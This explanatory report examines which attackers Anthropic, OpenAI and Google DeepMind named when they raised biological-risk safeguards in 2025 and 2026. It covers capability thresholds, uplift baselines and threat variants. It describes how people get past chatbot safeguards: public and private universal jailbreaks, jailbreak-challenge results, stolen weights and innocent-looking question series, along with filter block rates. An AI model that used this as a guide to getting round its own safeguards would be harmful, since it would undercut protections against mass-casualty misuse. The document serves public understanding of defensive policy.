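# The attackers named when AI developers raised their biological-risk safeguards in 2025

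## What the 2025 designations were and where attackers appear in them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from very large amounts of text, including a good deal about biology. A model that can explain to a student why an experiment failed might also be able to coach someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models have written policies for this possibility. Between May and August 2025, three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. None had established that its model could give the level of help its policy is meant to guard against.

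A threat actor, or attacker, is a person, group or state that a safeguard is meant to stop. Each company described its attacker in its own terms. The description also varies between parts of a policy, because the person who wants a weapon, the person who gets past a chatbot's refusals and the person who steals the model may be different people.

### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, an AI company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and commits to specific, stronger protections once a model has it. The level of ability that triggers these protections is called the capability threshold.

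Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out. Under this policy, models below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons have baseline protections called AI Safety Level 2, which include training to refuse dangerous requests and enough security to keep out most opportunistic thieves. Models at the threshold need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which consists of two stricter standards, one against misuse by users and one against theft of the model.

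To determine which level applies, staff first check whether a model is notably more capable than the last one that was fully tested. It gets a full assessment if its performance has improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in training compute, or if six months' worth of better techniques for getting more out of a model have accumulated. In that assessment, staff map the ways an attacker might use the model, test its abilities, try hard to draw out its best performance, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide.

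Anthropic must show that the model is far enough below the threshold, and if it cannot, it must act as though the model had crossed it. In a footnote, the company anticipated a long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

Testing the public version of a model would be misleading, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have answered. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed. Anthropic's policy requires testing without safety training because an attacker might get past the refusals, or steal the model and remove them. OpenAI also builds such versions. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for that release, OpenAI cautions that even these results are a lower bound, since better prompting or further training could bring out more capability.

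Testers look for uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model compared with the tools otherwise available. Search engines and university libraries already give a determined person some help, so an alarming answer from a chatbot may not be uplift. The companies chose different baselines. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) uses a person without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) uses the tools attackers had in 2023, when chatbots were already in wide use, although Anthropic's launch announcement referred to what people could do without large language models. The same model would usually show more uplift compared with having no chatbots than compared with the tools of 2023.

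The other two frameworks follow the same pattern under different names. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level and, above it, a Critical level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". It also has a lower alert threshold, so that staff know when a model is getting close to a critical capability level.

### Four releases in eleven weeks

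Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) record the designations.

| Date in 2025 | Release | Formal status | Reason given for acting early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Under ASL-3 safeguards; capability threshold neither confirmed nor ruled out | Clearly better test results than the previous model; a wish to have the protections working before they became necessary |
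| 17 July | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Treated as High in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence | Small gains over models already close to the threshold could add up to a crossing |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Alert threshold reached; capability threshold undecided | Enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to set off the early warning |
| 7 August | GPT-5, for its reasoning model gpt-5-thinking (OpenAI) | Treated as High in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence | Mainly organisational readiness for more capable updates |

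All four designations are precautionary, meaning that the company applied a threshold's safeguards without having established that the model had reached that threshold. The reasons for doing so differed.

Anthropic's previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed under the baseline protections, but it had improved enough on weapons-related proxy tasks that the company expected a successor to come near the threshold soon. Anthropic therefore decided that its next most advanced model would have ASL-3 safeguards even if nobody had determined that it needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready ahead of time and to start finding their faults early. Test results for Claude Opus 4 added to these reasons. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tests, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had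 tried before.

In its announcement, Anthropic presented the step as erring on the side of caution, which its policy permits, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further study put the model below the threshold. It also said the policy requires the higher standard whenever the company has not determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. It is probably fair to call the step both voluntary and required, because Anthropic made the decision first and the tests then failed to provide the proof needed to return to the baseline. "Could not rule out" describes the state of the evidence, and the model may still be well below the threshold.

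OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf, as High because it believed that small improvements across successive models could together carry a model over that threshold. It described its earlier models as already "on the cusp" of High, and each new model looked only slightly better than the last. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could pass the threshold without any one release showing a large jump, and OpenAI's reasoning guards against this. However, it doesn't show when the threshold was crossed, or whether it had been crossed by July.

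Three weeks later, OpenAI gave a different reason for designating GPT-5 as High. GPT-5 is a system of several models with a router that picks among them, and the designation applied to the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI repeated that it had no definitive evidence and again placed the model on the cusp, but this time it acted "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates. This reason fits the outside evidence, since the biosecurity group SecureBio found the helpful-only version broadly similar in capability to o3, an older OpenAI model that had never carried the designation. Anthropic had also cited readiness, along with changed test results, but for GPT-5 it was the main reason.

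Unlike the other two companies, Google DeepMind reported that its model had reached a threshold, the lower "alert" threshold. It based this mostly on exercises in which experts judged how far the model would help an attacker. It said more evaluation was needed for the higher capability threshold. Elsewhere in the same card, it wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold too, which is almost the same wording Anthropic used.

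Meeting an alert threshold does not show that the corresponding capability threshold has been reached. The same model had also met an alert threshold for cybersecurity, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it, but Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the capability threshold. Google DeepMind drew no such conclusion for CBRN. It added protections, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the internal case for them before launch.

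Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds cover all four CBRN categories, while OpenAI's covers only biology and chemistry. In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI have focused mainly on biology. The filters Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 initially dealt only with biological weapons, and OpenAI uses its biological tests as the indicator for the whole category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

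### One word, three people

In a hypothetical case, a science graduate wants to make a biological weapon but has never broken into a computer system and doesn't know how to get a chatbot to drop its refusals. A hobbyist in another country works out how to do that and posts the method online, for the satisfaction of having beaten the filter. Separately, a criminal gang copies the chatbot's model from its developer's servers and puts a version without safeguards on the internet. Neither the hobbyist nor the gang wants a weapon, but the graduate can use either the posted method or the copied model.

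The threat variants in Anthropic's deployment safeguards report include an attacker who uses a publicly known method of getting past the safeguards and another who uses a stolen model that someone else has made available.

The graduate is the attacker in the capability threshold, the person the model would uplift. Anthropic's wording refers to people with basic technical training, OpenAI's to a novice, and Google DeepMind's to a low-resourced actor. The threshold concerns how much more such a person could do with the model's full help than without it. Skill at defeating filters is irrelevant at this stage because a helpful-only model has no refusals to defeat.

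The hobbyist falls under misuse protection, which concerns what a user can get out of the released model. The companies added further safeguards behind the model's own refusals. Anthropic runs separate language models that check inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful material. OpenAI uses a fast filter to flag biology-related content and a slower reasoning model to judge whether the user may see it. Google DeepMind uses measures to stop dangerous answers, reviews usage afterward, and can disable the accounts of serious offenders.

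A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past such defences. The companies worry most about a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a field. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* defines it as a vulnerability that consistently bypasses the safety measures "across many topics". They worry less about single leaked facts, and Anthropic's new measures do not aim to block isolated facts that anyone can look up.

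Finding a universal jailbreak takes much more skill than using one. In a public challenge against an earlier version of its filters, Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past the defences on the first of eight questions, but only four who did so on all eight. Once someone has published a working method, other people need little more than an internet search to use it. Anthropic regards published jailbreaks as the most important case, but it still expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

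GPT-5 was the first model under a High biological designation that OpenAI offered to outside developers for use in their own products. OpenAI acknowledges that when a dangerous request comes through such a product, it can be hard to tell whether the user behind it is the developer or one of the developer's customers.

The gang is the attacker in the security standard, and its target is the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans, and so doesn't need a jailbreak to get past them. Anthropic requires a second person's approval before an employee can access the weights. It also limits outgoing data, so that a copy of such large files would leave slowly and give security staff time to notice. OpenAI singles out theft of a helpful-only version, which is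 used to measure how dangerous the model is, as a risk to guard against. Google DeepMind reported that its security already met the second level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is the level its framework requires for this threshold.

A company decides which thieves it commits to stopping separately from which people it fears the model would help. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves it must stop, but did not change whom it feared the model would help. A framework can also name a beginner in its capability threshold and an organised criminal group in its security standard without contradicting itself.

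One person can fill more than one role. Anthropic also considered a weapon-maker who discovers a universal jailbreak alone, and one who steals the weights for private use. It judged both unlikely. The first would have to find the jailbreak well before the many people who look for jailbreaks and report or publish them, and the second would have to get past the security around the weights.

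## Anthropic: individuals and groups with basic scientific training

Anthropic calls the capability threshold behind its May 2025 safeguards CBRN-3. A model crosses this threshold when it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds in obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". In its report on activating the safeguards, Anthropic gave an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of a basic STEM background.

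The phrase covers many people. The degree doesn't have to be in biology, so a civil engineer or a programmer would qualify. When Anthropic recruited novices for a trial, it chose people with STEM backgrounds and no biology experience. The threshold doesn't restrict the attackers' money, equipment, group size or motive. It does exclude experts, so a model that could help only trained virologists would not meet the CBRN-3 wording, however dangerous that help was.

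CBRN-3 lists obtaining, producing "or" deploying a weapon, so significant help with a single stage would be enough. In the activation report, Anthropic paraphrased this as helping people to create or obtain a weapon "and" deploy it, which sounds like help with the whole process. Anthropic did not comment on the difference, and it may not have been deliberate, but in 2026 the company put "and" into the threshold itself.

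### Why Anthropic chose the non-expert

Anthropic's case starts from the difficulty of the work. It consulted people with long experience in biosecurity, including staff of the consulting firm Deloitte and SecureBio, and attended a wider expert meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. From these discussions Anthropic concluded that the processes are "knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive, prone to failure", and often have at least one step where people get stuck. An expert already has much of the knowledge and skill, while an engineer who has never worked in a biology laboratory has almost none, will get stuck sooner, and may not be able to tell what went wrong. A model that can supply what is missing would therefore help the engineer more than the expert.

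Anthropic explained its argument to the public in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025). The internet already holds a lot of relevant information, but much of it is contradictory or misleading, and a website can't help someone who runs into trouble halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A good enough model could point to the reliable information, pass on practical know-how that is hard to find in writing, and help with problems as they came up. Anthropic also argued that laboratory supplies and equipment have become cheaper and more standardised. The difficulty of getting materials used to protect the public unintentionally. As that protection weakens, lack of know-how becomes a larger part of what still stops people.

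The size of this group is another reason for concern, though Anthropic mentions it only in passing. The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says, in its entry on the May 2025 revision, that the CBRN-3 threat models "entail large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". Far more people hold science or engineering degrees than can work with dangerous viruses. If even a tiny fraction of any population wants to commit mass murder, a model that brings weapons within reach of ordinary graduates creates many more potential attackers than one that makes virologists a little faster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, begins its discussion with a similar point, that people with modest means sometimes attempt mass murder, for all sorts of reasons, and might kill far more people if they had chemical or biological weapons.

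The difficulty of the work can also support the opposite conclusion. If the process fails this often, a person with a general degree may fail even with excellent advice, while a specialist who lacks one piece of knowledge might succeed with a little help. Much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. In a 2024 laboratory pilot with only eight participants, Anthropic found no sign that its model helped, but everyone did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think, but the result could equally mean that the internet was enough for such simple tasks.

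In its deployment safeguards report, Anthropic called the possibility that AI could help individuals get and use such weapons "uncertain and not yet empirically established". In the September post, it said that help for non-experts was "far from the only scenario" for biological risk, that governments know more than it does about what attackers are planning, and that its own staff disagree about the size of the danger. Its focus on non-experts is therefore based on a judgement about whom a model would help most, and Anthropic did not present evidence that such people were trying to build weapons with Claude.

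### Seven ways to get the model's help

The deployment safeguards report describes seven threat variants. In each, someone wants to make a weapon of the kind Anthropic's filters cover and needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The variants differ in how that person gets access. The table gives Anthropic's view of each variant in May 2025.

| Variant | How the attacker gets help | Anthropic's judgement |
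|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search | The most important and most likely variant |
| 2 | Finds such a jailbreak alone and keeps it private | Unlikely, because the attacker would have to be well ahead of everyone else looking for jailbreaks |
| 3 | Gets a private jailbreak from someone else, for example on a black market | Unlikely, because several improbable things would have to happen together |
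| 4 | Exploits an exemption for trusted customers, by gaining one or by stealing a customer's access key | Unlikely, because Anthropic vets these customers, watches their usage and looks for leaked keys |
| 5 | Steals the model weights for private use | Unlikely, because theft would be very hard for the vast majority of attackers |
| 6 | Uses a copy without safeguards that another thief has made widely available | Unlikely, because the theft is hard and the copy would have to spread without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down |
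| 7 | Gets enough help from questions that look harmless | Unlikely, because Anthropic designed its filters to catch this |

Public jailbreaks come first because models without the new filters were vulnerable to them. When Anthropic wrote its commitment, almost anyone could easily find and use universal jailbreaks, and many still worked on most AI models in May 2025.

Public jailbreaks also best suit the person CBRN-3 describes, because finding a jailbreak alone or breaking into Anthropic's systems takes a second skill, much rarer than basic scientific training. In the public challenge against Anthropic's earlier filters, the four people who got the model to answer all eight questions each spent an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. Few people would be both weapon-makers and gifted jailbreakers.

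Anthropic gives no probabilities for the other six variants and doesn't rank them against one another. Its reasons vary in strength. For a black-market purchase, the seller would have to find the jailbreak well before anyone else, sell it only to people who would keep it from Anthropic, and happen to have the weapon-maker among those few buyers. The weapon-maker would also have to accept a greater risk of detection. Those are many conditions, but whether they are all met depends partly on price. In May 2025 Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and said it would review the scheme if jailbreaks proved to be worth more than that. By February 2026 it had raised the maximum to $45,000.

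The trusted-customer variant is different because the attacker may be an expert. Customers apply for exemptions when the filters interfere with legitimate work, which for a biological-weapons filter will often be professional biology. Someone who gains an exemption honestly and then misuses it may have far more training than CBRN-3 describes, though someone who steals a customer's access key might not.

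In the last variant, the attacker asks a series of innocent-looking questions and puts the answers together, without defeating any safeguard. Anthropic thought this unlikely, but its explanation was mostly a description of what its filters are for. In tests before release, the filters blocked every item from Anthropic's own weapons-planning trial, but only 72.3% of the items in a public question set on laboratory virology and 64.6% in another on hazardous knowledge more generally. Anthropic had not expected to block everything in the public sets, because their makers had left out the most dangerous material, so the lower figures don't prove that the filters failed. But the results are little evidence of whether the filters would stop a patient attacker who never asks a question that looks weapons-related.

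### What Anthropic left out

The seven variants rest on two assumptions, each of which leads the analysis to give some threats less attention. Anthropic assumed that attackers need sustained help, so it "provisionally excluded" threats that don't involve using a model over weeks or months. It recognised that this might be wrong, because a non-expert might get a very useful plan quickly and then carry it out without the model. Anthropic said it could not be confident about how likely that was, but it thought someone with months to spend would gain much more from continuing advice.

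Anthropic also assumed that attackers would want the kinds of weapon it had designed its filters to cover. It admitted that its protection was weaker against people who use a different approach and people who need only a little guidance. It considered both less likely than the threats it had focused on.

These exclusions follow from how Anthropic read its own policy, which required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean finding the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that the policy could be read more strictly, as a duty to guard against every path or to stop the known ones with certainty. It rejected those readings because the policy calls for proportionate measures and says in several places that defences may need repair. Anthropic's reading is reasonable up to a point, since no filter catches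 everything, but it means Anthropic drew up the list of threats, decided how much protection the list required, and judged its own safeguards against it.

The first filters covered only biological weapons, a narrower scope than the CBRN-3 threshold, although Anthropic was considering adding other kinds of weapon. A physics graduate who wanted a radiological weapon would fit the CBRN-3 description, but in May 2025 would have faced the older baseline protections and not the new filters.

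The public challenge, one of Anthropic's main reasons for thinking universal jailbreaks are hard to find, is also limited as evidence because it used questions about chemical weapons and an earlier set of filters. Anthropic noted that the filters it later deployed might be easier to defeat, because they were smaller and set to block fewer legitimate requests, and that some questions are easier to get past a filter than others. It tested the newer filters through its bounty scheme and in other ways, and found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had a remedy for each.

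Anthropic's fixed baseline, the tools of 2023, is probably a better choice than comparing each model with whatever else is available at the time. Under a moving comparison, every release would look almost harmless next to a rival's slightly older model, and the standard would loosen a little each time. A fixed baseline captures the small gains that add up across releases. The disadvantage is that a model may be held responsible for help that an attacker could now find elsewhere.

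Anthropic did not publish the details of its misuse threat models, explaining in the activation report that it wanted to "avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". This is a good reason, because a public list of the weapons that worry Anthropic most, and of the steps where a model would help, could itself be useful to an attacker. But Anthropic's policy also required a "compelling case" that it had mapped out the threats well enough, and the deployment safeguards report has only one line under this requirement, which states that the details are internal only. Outsiders can learn that the attacker has a basic STEM background, but they can't check where such a person would fail without a model, or whether a model would get them past that point.

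The outside experts' involvement offers some reassurance, but they helped develop the threat models, so they were not independent reviewers of the result. Anthropic has since added a stronger check. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets outside reviewers of a Risk Report divide the work, but together they must cover the entire unredacted text.

### The attacker in Anthropic's public statements

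Anthropic's launch announcement gives a different picture of the attacker from its technical reports. Its main text doesn't mention basic STEM backgrounds. It defines the danger by the task, as help with "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows". Where it describes attackers, it says the ASL-3 standard gives a level of defence against both misuse and theft "suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers". That sounds like a capable criminal or terrorist organisation, whereas the person with a basic STEM background in the technical reports may never have taken a biology course.

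The two descriptions are compatible if "sophisticated" refers to skill at breaking through defences. Later in the announcement, Anthropic used nearly the same phrase for people trying to steal the model weights, which supports that reading. But Anthropic did not explain the difference, and a reader could easily take "sophisticated non-state attackers" to mean the people it feared Claude would help build a weapon.

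The September 2025 post is much closer to the technical reports. Anthropic said there that it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help "people with basic STEM backgrounds". It also used the terms novices, inexperienced actors and non-experts interchangeably. Its example of attackers who adopt new technology quickly was terrorist groups, which have taken up encrypted messaging and cryptocurrency. Such a group can consist of people with only basic training, so it falls within "individuals or groups". But a group with money might recruit a trained biologist, and then the CBRN-3 description would no longer fit.

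### The wording in 2026

Anthropic's description of the person at this level has barely changed since 2025. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and replaced CBRN-3 with a threshold for "non-novel" (already known) chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 described the people a model might help as "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". The undergraduate degree example, which came from the 2025 report, was now part of the threshold. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, uses the same description.

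Anthropic changed which weapons the threshold covers. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, explaining that access to materials limits those projects more than lack of knowledge does. The weapon must now have serious potential for catastrophic damage, and the help must cover both creating or obtaining it and deploying it. Together, these changes make the threshold somewhat harder to reach. Anthropic currently gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It thinks a chemical campaign would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable harm, which would give the authorities chances to stop it.

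The February *Risk Report* summarizes the threat as coming from "individuals or small groups with limited resources" and does not mention education, although Anthropic went on to say that a model could "raise novices to the level of experts". Limited resources are different from limited training, since a trained microbiologist working alone has a great deal of skill but few resources, while a wealthy group of amateurs has the reverse. The policy still refers only to technical background, so the new phrase probably describes the typical attacker rather than adding a condition.

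Anthropic also revised its list of ways to gain access, which now had eight variants, and completely redacted the new one. Public jailbreaks still came first, and Anthropic said it knew of none that had appeared since May 2025. It sounded slightly less sure that some of the others were unlikely. It now called it "plausible" that an attacker could find a jailbreak alone, though it still expected few such cases. It said stealing the weights would be very challenging for "the majority" of attackers, where it had earlier written "the vast majority". It described misuse of a trusted-customer exemption as unlikely "though not implausible", and it expected to grant more exemptions over time. One life sciences company could already have up to 10,000 exemptions.

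Anthropic was still unsure whether any model met the threshold, and said that the models under its stronger protections "potentially" did. Its reasons for doubt included uncertainty about attackers' skill levels, even though the threshold specifies their training, and a continuing disagreement among experts about tacit knowledge.

The larger change was the addition of a second attacker. In 2025 Anthropic's next threshold concerned moderately resourced state programmes. Version 3.0 replaced it with one for novel weapons, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of who might build them. Anthropic rewrote this threshold again in May 2026. The test in version 3.4 is whether a model could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.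 Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international universities. The new test also compares the model with the AI of 2023.

At both levels, the danger is that a model will provide expertise the attackers lack. The graduate wants a known weapon and lacks nearly all of the expertise needed to make it, while the well-resourced team wants a new weapon and lacks only the rarest part of that expertise.

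In its system cards, Anthropic calls these two levels of ability CB-1 and CB-2. The company gave the June 2026 models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the CB-1 designation but not CB-2, though their system card, *Claude Fable 5*, describes the CB-2 decision as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The card for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, from the same month, describes the first kind of attacker differently, as people "who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons", and doesn't mention a degree.

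Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, follows the same pattern. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against CB-2 in an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, and these limit how far it can replace scarce experts. In May 2025, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out CB-1, the lower level. Treating a model as having an ability is less than showing that it does, but it means that the person with basic technical training is no longer the main subject of debate. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, likewise observes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help such people with known weapons, so its assessment now centres on whether a model can replace experts or speed them up.

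The people Anthropic names when it explains its safeguards have changed more than the threshold has. In August 2026, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warned of "sophisticated actors" who can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Partly because of these concerns, Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In 2025, it had listed the risk from innocent-looking questions last and considered it unlikely. By 2026, the attacker it had in mind for this method was a trained scientist who knows what a normal request looks like.

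A month later Anthropic reported a case of that kind. It said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Their intentions are unclear from that wording, and one case is weak evidence about who is most dangerous. Scientists are also more likely to attract attention because they ask far more questions about biology than other people do. Even so, these users clearly had more training than the person Anthropic had described in 2025.

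In November 2026, Anthropic again considered the higher threshold, for novel weapons, and judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. People with only a basic technical background will normally use Fable 5.2, and many of those approved for Mythos 5.2 will be professional scientists.

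## OpenAI: novices first, experts second

In April 2025 OpenAI set the threshold that it later applied to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". It compares the help with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so this baseline, unlike Anthropic's, includes search engines but no modern chatbots.

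Beside the threshold, OpenAI names the harm as more frequent biological or chemical terrorism "by non-state actors". It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The attacker in the High threshold is therefore a would-be terrorist with some technical background and no government backing, who wants a known kind of weapon and could hurt thousands of people with it.

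OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that existing tools could not bring about the outcome at that scale, for that cost or "by that threat actor". A known weapon that once took a government programme to make therefore counts as new if a model lets a graduate make it.

This novice is a beginner in biology, but OpenAI assumes they are much more skilled at getting answers out of a model. It tests helpful-only versions at their highest settings and with the best supporting software, to approximate the most that attackers could extract. Few people with a basic technical background would use a model that well, so the method is cautious.

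The 2021 baseline is fixed, but OpenAI could change its safeguards. If another company released a High model without comparable protections, OpenAI might adjust its own. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. OpenAI presumably reasons that an attacker whom ChatGPT turned away would go to the less guarded model.

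### What OpenAI means by a novice

The word "relevant" leaves some doubt about who the definition covers. A biology student clearly has a relevant background, but a programmer or a civil engineer might not. Anthropic's "basic STEM background" covers all three. OpenAI probably meant something nearly as broad, because it recruited novices for a test from STEM fields other than biology. The definition excludes people with no technical background, although many readers would picture such a person when they see the word "novice".

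In June 2025 OpenAI warned that it expected upcoming models to reach High. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025) restated the threshold in a footnote as help for "novice actors with basic relevant training". "Training" is slightly narrower than "background", since people can pick up technical knowledge at work without a formal course. But OpenAI probably didn't intend a change, since the footnote was a summary that also left out the 2021 baseline and the word "known".

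In the main text of the post, OpenAI wrote that future models might help "people with minimal expertise" to recreate biological threats and "highly skilled actors" to create bioweapons. The High threshold covers only the first group, so it did not require OpenAI to plan for expert attackers, but OpenAI had named them publicly a month before it released ChatGPT agent.

News coverage focused on novices. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted OpenAI's phrase "novice uplift", and Fortune (2025) explained it as allowing people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said AI could not yet create "novel, completely unknown" biological threats, which fits the threshold, since it covers only known threats. He expected some of o3's successors to reach High.

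When ChatGPT agent came out in July, OpenAI summarised the threshold again, as whether the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". This version has no definition of a novice, no baseline and no mention of chemical weapons. The missing definition matters because a complete beginner needs far more help than a chemistry graduate, so a company that took "novice" to mean a complete beginner would conclude much later that its model had reached the threshold.

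### From attacker profiles to two pathways

OpenAI developed its threat model for ChatGPT agent with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, and a wider group that included SecureBio reviewed it. OpenAI and the specialists started with the harms a highly capable model might lead to and the scenarios in which those harms could arise. For each scenario, they asked how an attacker would get to a weapon, which steps the attacker would have to get past, and what part AI would play in those steps. They then looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems that the attacker would exploit, and for ways to fix them.

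OpenAI distinguished the types of attacker in the scenarios by their motivations, resources and capabilities. An attacker may have some of these and lack others. A rich extremist group with no scientists, for example, would ask a model for different things than a laboratory technician with a grudge, who has some capability but hardly any money. OpenAI did not publish its attacker profiles. It released a summary of an internal report and withheld details that might be useful to attackers, so outsiders don't know how many profiles there were or which ones the company took most seriously.

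OpenAI used four criteria to choose which scenarios to focus on. The scenario had to be among the most plausible, given the state of biology and of AI. AI had to play a central part in giving the attacker extra ability. The harm had to pass a significant threshold, and the scenario had to be useful for learning about other cases.

The second criterion has the largest effect on who is left. It excludes any team that could build its weapon without AI, however dangerous, because a chatbot's safeguards would make little difference to that team. The fourth is unrelated to danger, since analysts can learn a lot about other attacks from a scenario that isn't the most likely one. OpenAI's choice of attackers is best understood as a guide to where its safeguards could do some good rather than a ranking of the world's most dangerous people. OpenAI had conceded in June that its assessments depend on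 hard-to-test assumptions about how people would make such weapons.

This work produced two pathways. In Pathway 1, the model helps novices acquire or create known biological threats and deploy them. OpenAI calls this "the threshold of record", but it does not exactly match the framework's wording. Under the framework, a model meets the threshold if it enables a novice to create a known threat. Pathway 1 also includes novices who acquire the threat without creating it, adds deployment, and leaves out chemical weapons.

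In Pathway 2, the model directly helps experts create, modify and deploy known biological threats. The experts OpenAI consulted raised this scenario during threat modelling, and OpenAI said it had addressed it before launch, although its framework did not require this. The High threshold refers to novices, and the Critical threshold mentions experts only in connection with highly dangerous novel threats. A model could therefore be very useful to a trained scientist working with a known threat and still fall below High, as long as it was of little use to a novice.

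OpenAI did not explain why its advisers were worried about experts. One likely reason is that people with laboratory experience can carry out a model's suggestions and notice when it is wrong. Outside specialists who later tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought such people would gain a great deal from it. Pathway 1 covers a large group of people who would each probably fail. The group in Pathway 2 is smaller, but each member has a better chance of succeeding, so a company that planned only for Pathway 1 would be trusting people with biology doctorates not to misuse its models.

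Pathway 2, unlike Pathway 1, also includes the word "modify". A sufficiently modified known threat may be hard to tell from a novel one, so the most serious cases in Pathway 2 come close to the Critical level.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed the July designation. NTI's *Risky Business* calls it a "significant step" and describes OpenAI's approach as putting safety and security first. NTI labelled the two pathways "Novice Uplift" and "Expert Enhancement", and its summary of the first refers to beginners who learn to make or use dangerous biological materials. "Beginners" again covers a slightly broader group than OpenAI's framework does.

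### The steps that different attackers share

To decide where to put its defences, OpenAI worked out in detail how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and catalogued dozens of methods across the phases. It then looked for "critical steps". A critical step must be necessary, so that an attacker who fails at it gives up or loses a lot of time. It must also be common to several types of attacker, such as nation states, terrorist organisations and lone attackers, and AI must play a central part in completing it. OpenAI also marked "semi-critical" steps, which are common and easier with AI, but which some attackers could do without.

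The approach saves effort because, if every route to a weapon passes through the same few steps, the defender can concentrate on those steps without guessing who the attacker will be.

The second condition includes states because they are one source of knowledge about what making a weapon involves. This doesn't mean that OpenAI undertook to stop them. A step that both governments and terrorist groups have to get past could count as critical under OpenAI's conditions, but a step found only in government programmes could not, even if that was where a model would help a government most. Because OpenAI wrote "and/or" in its list of attackers, a step shared by terrorist organisations and lone attackers could also qualify without appearing in any state programme.

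The safeguards at a critical step would hinder a government scientist who tried to use ChatGPT for weapons work, but not by much. The first condition assumes that failing at a step stops or greatly delays the attacker. That is reasonable for a novice with nobody else to ask, but a state can give the problem to its own specialists or use another model. The harm OpenAI attached to the High threshold is terrorism by non-state actors. OpenAI did not mention governments in either pathway, though the experts in Pathway 2 might work for one.

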